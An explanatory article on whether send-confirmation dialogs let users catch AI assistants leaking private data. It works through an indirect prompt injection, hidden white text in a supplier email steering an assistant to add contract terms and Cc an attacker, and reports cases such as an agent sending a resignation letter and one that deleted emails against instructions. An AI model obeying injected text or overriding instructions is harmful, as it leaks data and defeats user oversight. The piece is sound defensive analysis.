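# Do people catch data leaks when an AI assistant asks before sending?

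## What a send-confirmation dialog asks the user to check

A send-confirmation dialog is the prompt in which an AI assistant asks its user to approve an email, chat message or calendar invite before it goes out. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can connect to a person's mailbox and calendar, read their contents, and write and send messages. The dialog helps the user catch ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a tone they dislike. Vendors also present it as a security measure, because an outsider can write an email that leads the assistant to put private information in a message to someone with no right to it. How much the user's approval protects against such a leak depends on what the dialog shows and what the user knows when it appears.

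### From the mailbox to the dialog

A language model only produces text, so to act on a mailbox it issues a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. For "send", the inputs are the recipients, subject, body and attachments. Ordinary software then carries out the request. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, gives every tool a name and a schema that lists its expected inputs. The directory page for Anthropic's *Gmail* connector, which links Claude to Google's mail service, lists `search_threads` and `get_thread` for finding and reading mail, `create_draft` for drafting it, and `reply`, `forward` and `send_message` for sending it.

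Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture maker asks an AI assistant to reply to the timber supplier and confirm that the company can take delivery on the 14th. The assistant reads the whole email thread, including a message sent from a compromised account at the supplier. Below the signature in that message, the attacker has hidden instructions in white text on a white background. They direct any assistant handling the thread to restate the agreed price, discount and termination terms "for the record" and to copy in an address whose domain differs from the supplier's by one hyphen. The assistant finds the contract in the mailbox and drafts a reply that confirms the 14th, lists the contract terms in a second paragraph, and includes the attacker's address in the Cc line.

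The attack in this example is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. If the reply is sent, private data goes to someone not entitled to it, which is called exfiltration. TechInformed reports that the UK government's AI Playbook attributes the weakness to models' inability to separate system instructions from user-supplied text.

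OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead. Malicious instructions can also be in plain view. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack that reads like a routine follow-up about restructuring, with action items, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, so a dialog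 matters only when the model has not refused and the draft is already wrong.

The dialog appears between the tool call and its execution. Everything before that point has usually run without a prompt. The Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) explains how software can use labels on tools to decide when to ask. It might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server marks read-only, and require confirmation for one marked destructive. Under such a rule, the manager would see no prompt while the assistant searched for the contract. The only prompt would come after the terms were already in the draft, and the email that led the assistant to include them would be further up the thread, outside the dialog.

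The protocol's specification says that clients, the applications in which people use the model, "SHOULD" show users a tool's inputs before calling it, with the stated aim of avoiding malicious or accidental exfiltration. In standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, which developers may decline. Products differ in how far they follow it. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies or forwards, except in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's confirmation for most actions.

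### The fields that can leak

OpenAI advises users to pause at each confirmation request and check whether the action is the one they wanted and whether the information it shares is appropriate for the situation. This is a lot to check, because each part of a message can leak information and judging each part requires different knowledge.

| Field | How it can leak | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
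| To, Cc | Each address receives the entire message | Who is behind the address, and whether that person may have all of the content |
| Bcc | The same, and the other recipients cannot see it | That the field has an address in it at all, and why |
| Subject | It appears in inbox lists and notifications | Whether the topic itself is confidential |
| Body | Private facts sit among sentences the user expected | Where each fact came from, and whether every reader already has it |
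| Quoted thread | Old messages travel to new recipients | What people wrote earlier, often several screens down |
| Attachments | A whole file goes out | The contents of the file, beyond its name |
| Invite description | Every guest can read it | The same as for an email body |
| Guest list | Guests may learn who else is coming | Who each guest is, and who may know of the meeting |

The format of a message can make it harder to check. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* specifies that the tool for drafting Gmail messages accepts each recipient only as a bare email address, without a display name, so a manager who knows the supplier's staff by name has to recognise them by address. The tool also accepts both a plain-text body and an HTML body, and when both are present, the plain text is only an alternative version. Most mail programs show the HTML, so a dialog built from the plain text could show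 the user a harmless message while the recipient reads a different one.

The tool call for a reply includes the original message's identifier but not its text, which the software adds to the reply. Attachments are encoded as base64, which people can't read. So a developer who took the protocol's advice literally and displayed the raw inputs would show the manager an identifier instead of the thread and a long string of unreadable characters instead of the file.

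Calendar invites can also leak information in ways a user may miss. Google's *Events* reference lists a description, up to 25 attachments and a guest list, and by default guests can see one another and invite others. A title such as "Ending the timber contract" gives away most of the sensitive information even without a description. The reference also lists "shared" extended properties, which are data that software can add to an event and that are copied to other attendees' calendars. Few dialogs seem likely to display these properties.

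In the running example, the manager needs to know that the second paragraph contains contract terms nobody asked for and that the Cc address does not belong to the supplier. Either change alone could pass as normal, because the supplier already knows the terms and people often add colleagues to threads. Together the two changes leak the terms, which someone checking the fields one at a time may well miss.

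### Why people want a human there

The case for approval rests on what the user knows and when the question comes. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a security check must decide whether an action matches what the user wants, but that the user's request is too imprecise to settle this. The request "Reply to the supplier," for example, leaves open whether to include the contract terms. They think a better model would not solve the problem, because the text does not contain the user's context or tolerance for risk. Text that manipulates the model may also manipulate a second model set to watch it. That leaves the user as the only "ground-truth oracle" for their own intent, with a veto over high-stakes actions.

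A check is most useful just before an email leaves, because the sender cannot reliably pull it back out of another company's mail system. OpenAI describes the same point in terms of a source, through which an attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the source is the email with the white text and the sink is the send function. A dialog at the sink can work even when nobody has recognised the source. OpenAI's stated goal is that potentially sensitive information should not be transmitted "silently or without appropriate safeguards".

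This argument supports asking the user more strongly than it supports relying on the answer. The manager knows best what they wanted, but may know no more than the assistant about whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the supplier's accounts department. Wang and colleagues also treat industry practice as validation, because 15 of the 21 production systems they examined ask for approval while the agent runs. But that count shows what vendors chose to build, and approval is easy to build and leaves the final decision with the customer. The count doesn't measure how many bad actions users refused. Wang and colleagues also say that approval burdens users more than any other mechanism they studied and turns people into "OK-button machines". The decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

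One response is to ask less often. The protocol's blog quotes a proposal to block an action with "exfiltration potential", or require explicit approval for it, only when the session is "tainted", which here would mean the assistant has read untrusted content. This could remove many prompts from coding or file work, but it would remove few from email, because an assistant replying to an outsider has nearly always read the outsider's message.

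### Four conditions for stopping the leak

Once the assistant has produced the bad draft, approval stops it only if four things happen:

1. The assistant asks the user before sending.
2. The dialog shows the real message, with nothing omitted or reworded (a faithful display).
3. The user notices that something is wrong.
4. The user refuses.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones have gone well, so the probability of stopping the leak is a product of conditional probabilities:

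P(stopped) = P(asked) × P(real message shown, if asked) × P(noticed, if asked and shown) × P(refused, if asked, shown and noticed)

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the assistant asks in 90% of cases, 80% of those dialogs are faithful, 15% of users who see a faithful dialog notice the problem, and 90% of those who notice it refuse. The dialog would then stop about one leak in ten (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.9 ≈ 0.10), even though three of the four steps work at least 80% of the time.

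Improving noticing raises the result most here because it is the lowest of the four factors. Making the other three perfect would raise the result from 9.7% to only 15%, while perfect noticing alone would raise it to about 65%. Five percentage points more noticing would bring it to 13.0%, compared with about 10.3% for five points more on any one of the other factors. The order changes with other inputs. If an agent sends without asking, the first factor is zero, so better noticing would not change the result.

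The formula leaves out cases where the manager stops the leak by accident, for example by rejecting the draft because it is too long. It also treats refusal as all or nothing, although the manager could stop this leak by deleting the extra recipient and leaving the terms in. The third factor depends on the attacker as well as the person checking, because the attacker writes the injected instructions and can try to make the added paragraph and address look as if they belong.

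### Noticing, identifying and refusing

Researchers measure different steps in this process, and their numbers are easy to confuse. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 people work with agents that the experimenters had manipulated. Its perception rate is the share of participants who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" when a survey after the tasks asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Its accurate identification rate counts only those who also described the attack correctly in their own words. Both rates were low, and the later section on experiments gives the figures.

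 Both rates came out low.

Neither number is a catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses. In the study's mail scenario, the agent replies automatically with leaked information and then deletes the evidence, so participants had no draft to reject. A perception rate can be higher or lower than a catch rate. A manager may find the extra address odd, assume the assistant had a reason, and press send. Another may reject drafts all day out of general distrust and catch nearly everything without noticing any specific problem. A catch rate therefore means little without the share of harmless messages that the same reviewer refuses.

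In the formula, a perception rate corresponds roughly to the third factor, and a catch rate among people who saw a faithful dialog corresponds roughly to the third times the fourth (0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%, with the invented numbers). A survey may overstate the third factor, because a question about anything unusual can jog the memory, and counting "Unsure" raises the rate further. It could also understate it, because a dialog shows the user the draft at the moment of decision, while a survey comes afterwards. Li and colleagues point to a tendency that could make users of a dialog notice less. A person who has delegated a task tends to stop asking "Is this safe?" and to ask "Is this done?", and for the purchasing manager the task is done when the reply confirms the 14th.

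A user can stop a single message without identifying the attack, but the next draft may have the same problem. Suppose the manager cancels because the second paragraph looks out of place, and tells the assistant to try again. The email with the white text is still in the thread, so the assistant reads it again and may write another draft with the same address in Cc.

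## When Claude and other assistants ask before sending

Claude had long been able to read and summarise Gmail messages when Android Authority (2026) reported on 19 August that users could now ask it to write and send replies. Anthropic had added sending to Claude's Microsoft 365 connector six weeks earlier, according to its *Release notes*, but administrators must turn it on. In the example of the timber supplier, whether the purchasing manager sees a dialog now depends on the session's mode, the permission set for each tool and the organisation's policy.

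### Claude's Gmail connector

According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, each of Claude's tools is set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". Read-only tools default to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete default to "Needs approval", so Claude asks before sending unless the user changes the setting. Adding a label and marking a message as spam also need approval by default, so a manager who has Claude tidy an inbox could approve dozens of harmless changes before being asked to approve a reply that contains contract terms.

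In Auto mode, Claude can send, reply and forward without asking, unless the automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". A flag doesn't always lead to a dialog either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check blocks a risky action while Claude looks for another route. If the check lets the reply to the supplier through, the manager may first see the extra Cc address in the Sent folder, if at all.

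This email is hard for the check to catch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the check tests whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted repository. Email has no obvious equivalent. A reply to a supplier always leaves the company, and the manager asked for a reply, so the only signs of trouble are one extra address and one extra paragraph. A later section covers the results of Anthropic's tests of the check on programming commands.

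Anthropic wrote that article in August about Claude Code alone. On 22 October it added that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. In late November, Anthropic's help page for the connector still described asking as the default "outside Auto mode". That is accurate but easy to misread, because a Pro subscriber who opens a new session and has never changed the settings is probably in Auto mode, where that default doesn't apply.

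Users who want the dialog back can switch the session to Manual, in which Claude asks before each action, or set an individual tool to "Always ask" where Anthropic offers that choice. The second option would let the manager keep Auto mode for searching and labelling and still approve outgoing mail. But a manager who changed only `send_message` would still get no dialog for the reply in the example, because `reply` is a separate tool.

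On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the connector before any member can use it. Owners also decide whether members may let these actions run without asking each time, and an approval requirement set by the organisation applies in Auto mode too. An organisation can also require approval for reading email, though Claude then can't open attachments. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have been able to choose which tools each role gets, so they could give staff the drafting tool but none of the three sending tools. The manager would then send the draft from Gmail, where an ordinary compose window shows the recipients and text, but would still have to notice the extra address.

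These settings apply to the connector, but Claude can also reach a mailbox through the browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an extension that operates websites for the user. Permissions are mainly set per website. If a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before downloading a file, granting an authorisation or entering potentially sensitive information, but the guide doesn't mention pressing Send among these exceptions. The newer version of the extension's side panel defaults to auto mode. For "messages sent as you", Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider switching to manual approval.

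### The reaction in August

Anthropic announced the feature with the line "You control when it needs your approval." 9to5Google wrote that Claude could send a reply "sight-unseen", but noted that approval was the default. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* gathered responses from X. One user worried that Claude would hallucinate and reveal their costs or another client's intellectual property to a client. Another joked that the difficult email would be the apology afterwards. A few posts chosen by a journalist are weak evidence of how Gmail users feel in general, but the people quoted feared Claude's own mistakes, and none of them mentioned an outsider steering it.

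Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* does raise that possibility, and calls prompt injection the most dire risk. In its example, an attacker uses Claude to collect verification codes for the victim's other accounts. Engadget first recommends leaving approval on, which it calls the best defence, though it says a significant risk remains. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* also urges caution and suggests testing the feature first.

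The advice is sensible, because without a dialog the manager has no chance to refuse, and keeping it takes only a few seconds per email. But Engadget offers no evidence about how often people spot an injected message once they see it, and its argument doesn't justify the phrase "best defence". The wording is also out of date. In August a user could follow the advice by leaving the default alone, but after the October change many users would have to select Manual or "Always ask" themselves.

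Some users want assistants to ask less often. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user complained in June 2026 about confirming every small update to Notion, a notes and project-planning tool. The user asked for permanent permission for specific actions, or a 30-minute window for bulk updates. This complaint and the opposite one, that assistants don't ask often enough, are both reasonable, because a change to a project's status field is easy to reverse but an email to a client isn't. Vendors have mostly responded by sorting actions into levels of risk.

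### How ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot compare

OpenAI explicitly sorts ChatGPT's actions by risk. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the setting "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless an account, workspace, app or connection setting overrides it. ChatGPT then approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones "may require confirmation or be denied", according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. OpenAI lists sending an email, message or invitation among the actions that may need additional review, but it does not promise that ChatGPT will ask every time. A user who wants a firmer rule can choose "Allow read actions", under which ChatGPT asks before making any change.

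Two journalists who tried the feature in June saw somewhat different screens. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a dialog that explained the planned action and offered "Allow" and "Deny". The writer clicked "Details" to read the exact email, but someone in a hurry could have approved it from the description. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* describes an editable draft with a subject, a body and an empty recipient box. A confirmation followed the first time, but later drafts usually just had a Send button. Having the user type the recipient removes one opportunity for an attacker, but the attacker could still influence the body.

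Google takes a simpler approach for Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and its other office apps. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) says Gemini shows an interactive preview card, which the user can review, edit and confirm, before it sends an email or schedules a meeting. Google makes more cautious claims about Gemini Spark, an experimental agent that carries out longer tasks and schedules. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says Gemini "is designed to ask" before certain actions, including sending communications, but that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

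Microsoft 365 Copilot can send email through Copilot Chat or Copilot Cowork. In Chat, asking for an email opens an Outlook compose form inside the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Draft and send Outlook email directly in Copilot Chat* (2026). The form is on by default for licensed desktop users, according to the notice's July update (2026). Cowork, which handles tasks with several steps, asks before sending an email, posting in Teams or scheduling a meeting, and shows a preview with a button labelled "Send", "Post" or "Create", according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*.

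The dates in the table are those of the company page or the copy consulted. "Not stated" means the company's description doesn't settle the point.

| Product, source and date | What triggers a dialog | What it shows | Can the user edit there? | Can the user skip later dialogs? | Calendar invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Google connectors: Anthropic, 27 Nov 2026 | Send, reply and forward, outside Auto mode | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, unless an owner prevents it | Covered by a general rule on actions, outside Auto mode |
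| ChatGPT apps: OpenAI, 1 Sep 2026 | Depends on the setting; email may need extra review | The app and the proposed action | No edit button listed; iGeeksBlog edited the draft beforehand (June 2026) | "Always allow" for some personal accounts and actions | Invitations may need extra review |
| Gemini in Workspace: Google, 9 Sep 2026 | Sending email, scheduling meetings | Interactive preview card | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
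| Gemini Spark: Google, 24 Oct 2026 | "Certain actions", including sending communications | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not named separately |
| Copilot Chat: Microsoft, 7 Jul 2026 | The user sends from the form | Outlook compose form | Yes | Not stated | The notice covers email only |
| Copilot Cowork: Microsoft, 16 Jun 2026 | Email, Teams posts, meetings | Preview of the planned action | No edit button listed | Yes, "Always allow" | Yes |

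Being able to edit matters because the manager's draft is mostly right. On an editable card, they can delete the stray address and send the confirmation the supplier is waiting for. If the only options are "Allow" and "Deny", they have to reject the whole draft and ask again, which gives them a small reason to approve it even if something looks odd.

The option to skip later dialogs is a bigger concern. Microsoft calls it "Don't ask again" in its Cowork FAQ and says it covers similar actions in the current conversation. Suppose the manager picks this option when approving a harmless note to the supplier. If Cowork treats the next reply, which contains the contract terms, as similar, it sends that reply without a dialog. Microsoft also says Cowork takes no sensitive action without explicit consent, but here the manager would have consented before the draft with the contract terms existed.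 Wang and colleagues say more generally that "always allow" silently widens what the user trusts. OpenAI limits this risk by withholding "Always allow" from members of managed workspaces and from actions that need additional safety review.

When several requests are waiting, Cowork also offers an "Approve All" button, which would let one altered email through with the rest. Some actions get a full preview of their content and others only a summary, and the dialog marks medium and high risk with an indicator. The manager presumably already knows that sending email is consequential, and can't tell from a risk label that this email is worse than the last one.

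### Who decides that a dialog appears

Sometimes the dialog appears because the model judged that it should ask. In other cases the surrounding software requires it, and the send function will not run until someone clicks. The two can look identical on screen, but they differ in the probability that the assistant asks at all, which is the first factor in the earlier formula.

When the model decides whether to show the dialog, the hidden text in the supplier's email can affect how likely it is to ask. The model has just followed the attacker's instructions when it decides whether to consult the manager, and the attacker can add a line saying that the manager has already approved the reply. An average rate of asking, measured on ordinary tasks, would therefore be too high for attacks like this one.

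A developer can hedge against this by adding other safeguards, as OpenAI did with Operator, its 2025 browser agent. The system card for the version built on the o3 model lists confirmation before final actions as one of several measures against prompt injection. The others included a separate monitor that paused the agent when it detected suspicious activity, and a "Watch Mode" that the agent required on high-risk websites such as email. Google describes Gemini Spark as "designed to ask", which doesn't specify which kind of dialog it uses.

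A user who writes "always ask me before sending" in the chat gets only a dialog that the model itself has to raise. Wang and colleagues say the agent interprets such natural-language policies with the same abilities that an injection may have compromised, and they compare this to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Instructions can also fail without an attacker. Engadget mentions that the agent OpenClaw ignored instructions and deleted the emails of an AI safety researcher at Meta.

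Software can enforce the confirmation step regardless of what is said in the conversation. *Choose a permission mode*, a copy of the Claude Code documentation from April 2026, notes that telling Claude to stop asking for permission does not change the mode. The same should hold for a sentence in an attacker's email. OpenAI used a similar mechanism for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that developers can connect to outside services. A forum thread, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, quotes the rule that if the developer marks an operation as consequential, ChatGPT must always prompt and offers no "always allow" button. Unmarked operations count as consequential unless they only fetch data. But a developer can also mark a sending operation as inconsequential, which makes the button appear, so the protection depends on developers labeling operations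 correctly.

The clearest example is a feature Microsoft plans for Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. The feature was still in development on 1 September, when Microsoft (2026) published a roadmap entry describing a switch for each tool that makes the agent pause for human approval "independent of the agent's instructions". Sending email is one of the suggested uses. The approver can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it, so even this design lets a person skip later approval requests.

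Auto mode falls between the two kinds. Software sends each action to the check, so the model writing the email can't simply skip it. But the check relies on judgement, so a misleading email might get past it. ChatGPT's "low-risk" setting also depends on a person or system classifying the action, and OpenAI says only that it considers the app's capabilities, permissions, workspace policies and safety protections.

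When a dialog depends on a judgement, the useful figure is how often the assistant asked when an action needed approval, ideally with injected instructions present. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't give this rate for email in their help pages on these features. The rate matters less with enforcement, because the software asks every time the rule applies, but enforcement doesn't determine what the person sees. Microsoft's planned request will describe "what the agent intends to do". If the description reads "Reply to supplier confirming delivery on the 14th", the manager could approve it without seeing the second paragraph or the Cc line.

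## A study of 300 people reviewing drafts that disclosed private information

Even if the dialog shows the purchasing manager the whole reply, including the second paragraph, the manager still has to notice that the contract terms don't belong there. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested something close to this in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, using ordinary drafts and no attacker. They had 300 people in the United States write a message, then showed them an AI agent's version that disclosed private information. 48.0% of them preferred the agent's version or thought both were good.

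### What the participants did

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and assigned each one of six scenarios. A participant might play a therapist posting on Facebook, or someone answering a message from their mother. Everyone received invented background material, such as notes and messages, and wrote what they would normally write. The survey blocked copying and pasting so that people wouldn't have a chatbot write for them.

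The survey then introduced an agent that could look up the same material, and presented its message as ready to send. Participants chose the agent's message, their own, or "Both look good to me", and explained why. The survey first mentioned privacy after this step, when it listed the sensitive items in the agent's message and had participants rate how harmful each disclosure would be on a seven-point scale. The question named the kind of information, the recipient, and the person or company whose privacy was at stake.

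Every agent draft contained a leak by design. The drafts came from PrivacyLens, a set of test cases for measuring whether language models respect privacy. The researchers picked six cases in which the draft included every item that PrivacyLens lists as sensitive.

### What counts as a leak

PrivacyLens builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that sharing information is a violation when it breaks the norms of the setting, and that no information is private or public in itself. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists five things that determine those norms: the type of data, the sender, the person the data is about, the recipient, and the terms on which the sender shares it. Changing one of them can turn an ordinary message into a leak, as happens when the attacker's address is added to the Cc line of the reply to the timber supplier.

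Norms describe what most people would expect, but individuals differ, so Zhang and colleagues measured leaks in two ways. An "objective" leak is any item on the PrivacyLens list that appears in a message. A "subjective" leak is an objective leak that the participant also rated at least "somewhat harmful" to disclose. The last two columns below give the average leak rates in the messages participants wrote themselves.

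| Scenario | What the agent's draft disclosed | Participants who rated each item harmful | Own drafts, objective | Own drafts, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to colleagues on Slack | Rent increase and student loans; a tight budget | 66%, 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Facebook post about a trip | Flight, hotel check-in, name on the booking | 84%, 88%, 74% | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| Helping a friend get a job | A rival candidate's father in hospital; the rival's worry about the interview | 80%, 66% | 5% | 3% |
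| Therapist's Facebook post | Four facts about a named patient's recovery | 32% to 50% | 38.5% | 21% |
| Reply to a mother | The company's target markets; its financial projections | 54%, 64% | 11% | 3% |
| Book editor's Facebook post | A release date; marketing plans | 54%, 20% | 23% | 2% |

Participants were most protective of their own travel details and fairly relaxed about a patient's recovery from substance use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to see disclosing other people's information as less harmful than disclosing their own. The job scenario doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since most participants did mind telling a friend about a rival's sick father. But the concern still applies to work email, where the private information often belongs to an employer or a client. A user can read that information carefully and still see nothing wrong with sending it, so a dialog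 that displays the full text wouldn't help them.

The reply to the mother shows how mild a leak can look. When she asked how work was going, the agent, which ran on a Claude Sonnet model, wrote a friendly note that mentioned a charity run and some upcoming team-building. It also wrote that the team was focused on "expanding into emerging markets and the tech sector this quarter" and that the user had been analysing financial projections. The note contained no figures, and a participant could reasonably call it harmless. One participant did worry that the agent had shared work details that "might not be relevant or interesting to my mom". That person had noticed the sentences that leaked information but objected to them as dull, and the researchers classified the comment as a concern about mistakes, not privacy.

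### Why people chose the draft they chose

The researchers sorted participants with a clustering algorithm, which groups people whose answers are similar. The algorithm compared which draft they chose, whether their explanation mentioned privacy, whether they rated anything harmful, how much harmful information their chosen message contained, and how much they trusted the agent before and after. It found six patterns, and four people fitted none of them.

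| Pattern | People | Draft chosen | Saw harm when asked? | What drove the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 (28.3%) | Own | Yes | Privacy |
| B | 38 (12.7%) | Own | Yes | Sounding like themselves |
| C | 22 (7.3%) | Own | No | Sounding like themselves |
| D | 64 (21.3%) | Agent's, or both good | Yes | Usefulness of the agent's draft |
| E | 58 (19.3%) | Agent's, or both good | No | Usefulness of the agent's draft |
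| F | 29 (9.7%) | Mixed | Yes | Mostly reasons other than privacy; own drafts disclosed the same items |

People in Pattern A responded the way a vendor hopes users will when it adds a dialog. They noticed that the agent had revealed too much, said so, and kept their own version. Their median trust in the agent fell from "slightly trust" to "distrust" by the end of the survey.

The people in pattern D are the most worrying for anyone relying on approval. They were careful in their own writing, with an average subjective leak rate of only 9.6%, and they recognised the harm once the survey pointed it out. But 39 of them preferred the agent's message and 25 found both messages good. More than half of this group praised the agent's draft for being more detailed, which made it seem useful and accurate. In these scenarios, the extra detail that made the draft read better was often the private information.

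People in patterns B and C rejected the agent's draft because it didn't sound like them. In a real dialog, they would have stopped the leak by accident, and a better imitation of their style could have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about these two groups.

The exact number of patterns matters little because it ranged from four to nine, depending on how small a group the algorithm could form. Pattern A also looks tidy partly because the algorithm used both the choice of draft and the mention of privacy to form the groups. The underlying counts are more reliable. Before seeing the agent's draft, 15.3% of participants brought up privacy when asked about their concerns, while 63.7% said they preferred to review a message before the agent sent it. Many people evidently want to review messages for other reasons, such as errors and tone.

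### How much more private information would have gone out

The study's best-known result is that harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to somewhere between 38.4% and 55.0%. These figures are averages of a rate that the researchers calculated for each participant:

leak rate = harmful items in the message ÷ all listed items the participant rated harmful

Suppose a participant judges both items in the reply to the mother to be harmful. If their own reply mentions the target markets but not the projections, their rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If they pick the agent's reply, which contains both, their rate is 100%. A participant who judges neither item harmful gets 0% whichever reply they pick.

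For the participants' own drafts, the average was 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues then recalculated it for the messages people chose. It was 38.4% when they counted the agent's message only for people who strictly preferred it, and 55.0% when they also counted it for people who answered "both look good". They reasoned that the agent's message is the default in real use and that these people had no objection to it. This seems fair for a dialog with a Send button, where a user with no objection would probably press it.

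However, the 55.0% figure conflicts with other numbers in the same paper. The agent's draft was accepted by 144 people, meaning that they preferred it or found both drafts good. Of these, the 58 people in pattern E must count as zero because they rated nothing harmful. That leaves 86 people who accepted a draft containing something they minded. Even adding all 71 people whose own drafts contained a harmful item brings the total to only 157, or 52.3% of the sample. The average can't be higher than that because nobody's rate exceeds 100%.

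The group results imply a harmful disclosure rate of about 35%. The 93 people in patterns D and F all end up at 100%, and the other participants' own drafts add the equivalent of about 12 more people, for a total of 105 out of 300. The four people outside the patterns could raise the rate by about a percentage point. Counting everyone in pattern E as having leaked everything gives 54%, so the published calculation probably counted them that way. The method that gives 35% puts the strict figure near 29%. Harmful disclosure still roughly doubles, but the group results don't support the claim that it reaches more than half.

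A simpler count, which is more useful for judging approval, leaves out the 80 people in patterns C and E, who saw no harm even when asked. Of the remaining 220 or so, 86 (39%) accepted the agent's draft, 85 (39%) rejected it and gave a privacy reason, and the rest rejected it for other reasons. Counting every rejection as a catch gives a catch rate of about 61%, but only about two-thirds of those catches came from people who gave privacy as a reason.

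These results depend on ratings that people gave after a pointed question. In the mother scenario, the question called the information the company's "confidential strategy", and some participants may have agreed that disclosure was harmful only because of that wording. Zhang and colleagues argue that such informed answers are still the better standard, because people often don't recognise a harm until someone prompts them. A study by Guo and colleagues offers some support. Its 169 participants judged messages with varying amounts of detail and identifying information, and were less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent did the sharing. People who accept a revealing draft may therefore care about privacy but not be thinking about it. The question's influence also matters less for the timber contract, since hardly anyone would defend sending its terms to a stranger.

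### From the survey to a send dialog

Some features of the survey probably made leaks harder to spot than they would be in a real mailbox. Participants were role-playing with someone else's data and had nothing to lose, whereas the purchasing manager knows the contract and could get into trouble. The recipients were also legitimate, so the address line gave no reason for suspicion. The manager could notice a stray Cc address, although a later section shows how far that can be relied on. The survey also asked people which text they preferred without letting them edit either one, so someone who preferred the agent's reply to the mother might still have deleted the sentence about emerging markets before sending it.

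Other features made the task easier than a real approval. Participants had just read the background material and written their own message, which usually revealed less than the agent's, so they could compare the two. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that writing a draft first may have made people more careful. A real user sees only the agent's draft, and if they reject it, they have to ask again or write the message themselves. The researchers also discarded 167 of 467 responses, including those finished in under five minutes. Discarding rushed responses is good practice in a survey, but it removes some of the people who might approve a draft after a glance.

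Each participant judged only one draft, which always contained a leak. In everyday use, most drafts may contain no leak. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from teenage patients and the adults acting for them. In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A user who has approved a hundred harmless drafts is unlikely to read the next one as closely as a participant who saw only one.

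The study had no attacker, and an attacker could make leaks easier or harder to catch. Injected text may look out of place, as contract terms would in a note about a delivery date. But an attacker can also present the private information as helpful detail, and helpful detail appealed to the people in pattern D. The next section covers experiments with manipulated agents.

The drafts came from 2023 and 2024 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B. Models have since become better writers, which probably weakens the accidental protection in patterns B and C. Newer agents could offset this by leaking less, but Goel and Gurevych (2026) found in *Capable but Careless* that 12 of 15 frontier agents still leaked in more than half of the test scenarios. The rate in ordinary email is probably lower, because the test targets situations in which agents are prone to overshare.

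### Later experiments with an approval step

The survey's biggest gap is that nobody had to approve anything. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, filled that gap. In the study, 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Participants first listed real facts that they didn't want the others to know, such as a debt or a medical appointment.

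In one of the nine versions of the experiment, the agent knew these secrets and had to get the participant's approval or edits before sending each message. All 50 people in this group received at least one draft that contained a secret. Afterwards, 31 of them (62%) said the agent's messages had contained sensitive information, and 30 of those 31 had removed at least some of it. The earlier formula multiplies the chance of noticing (0.62) by the chance of acting on it (0.97), which gives about 0.60. The shortfall came almost entirely from the 19 people who didn't notice.

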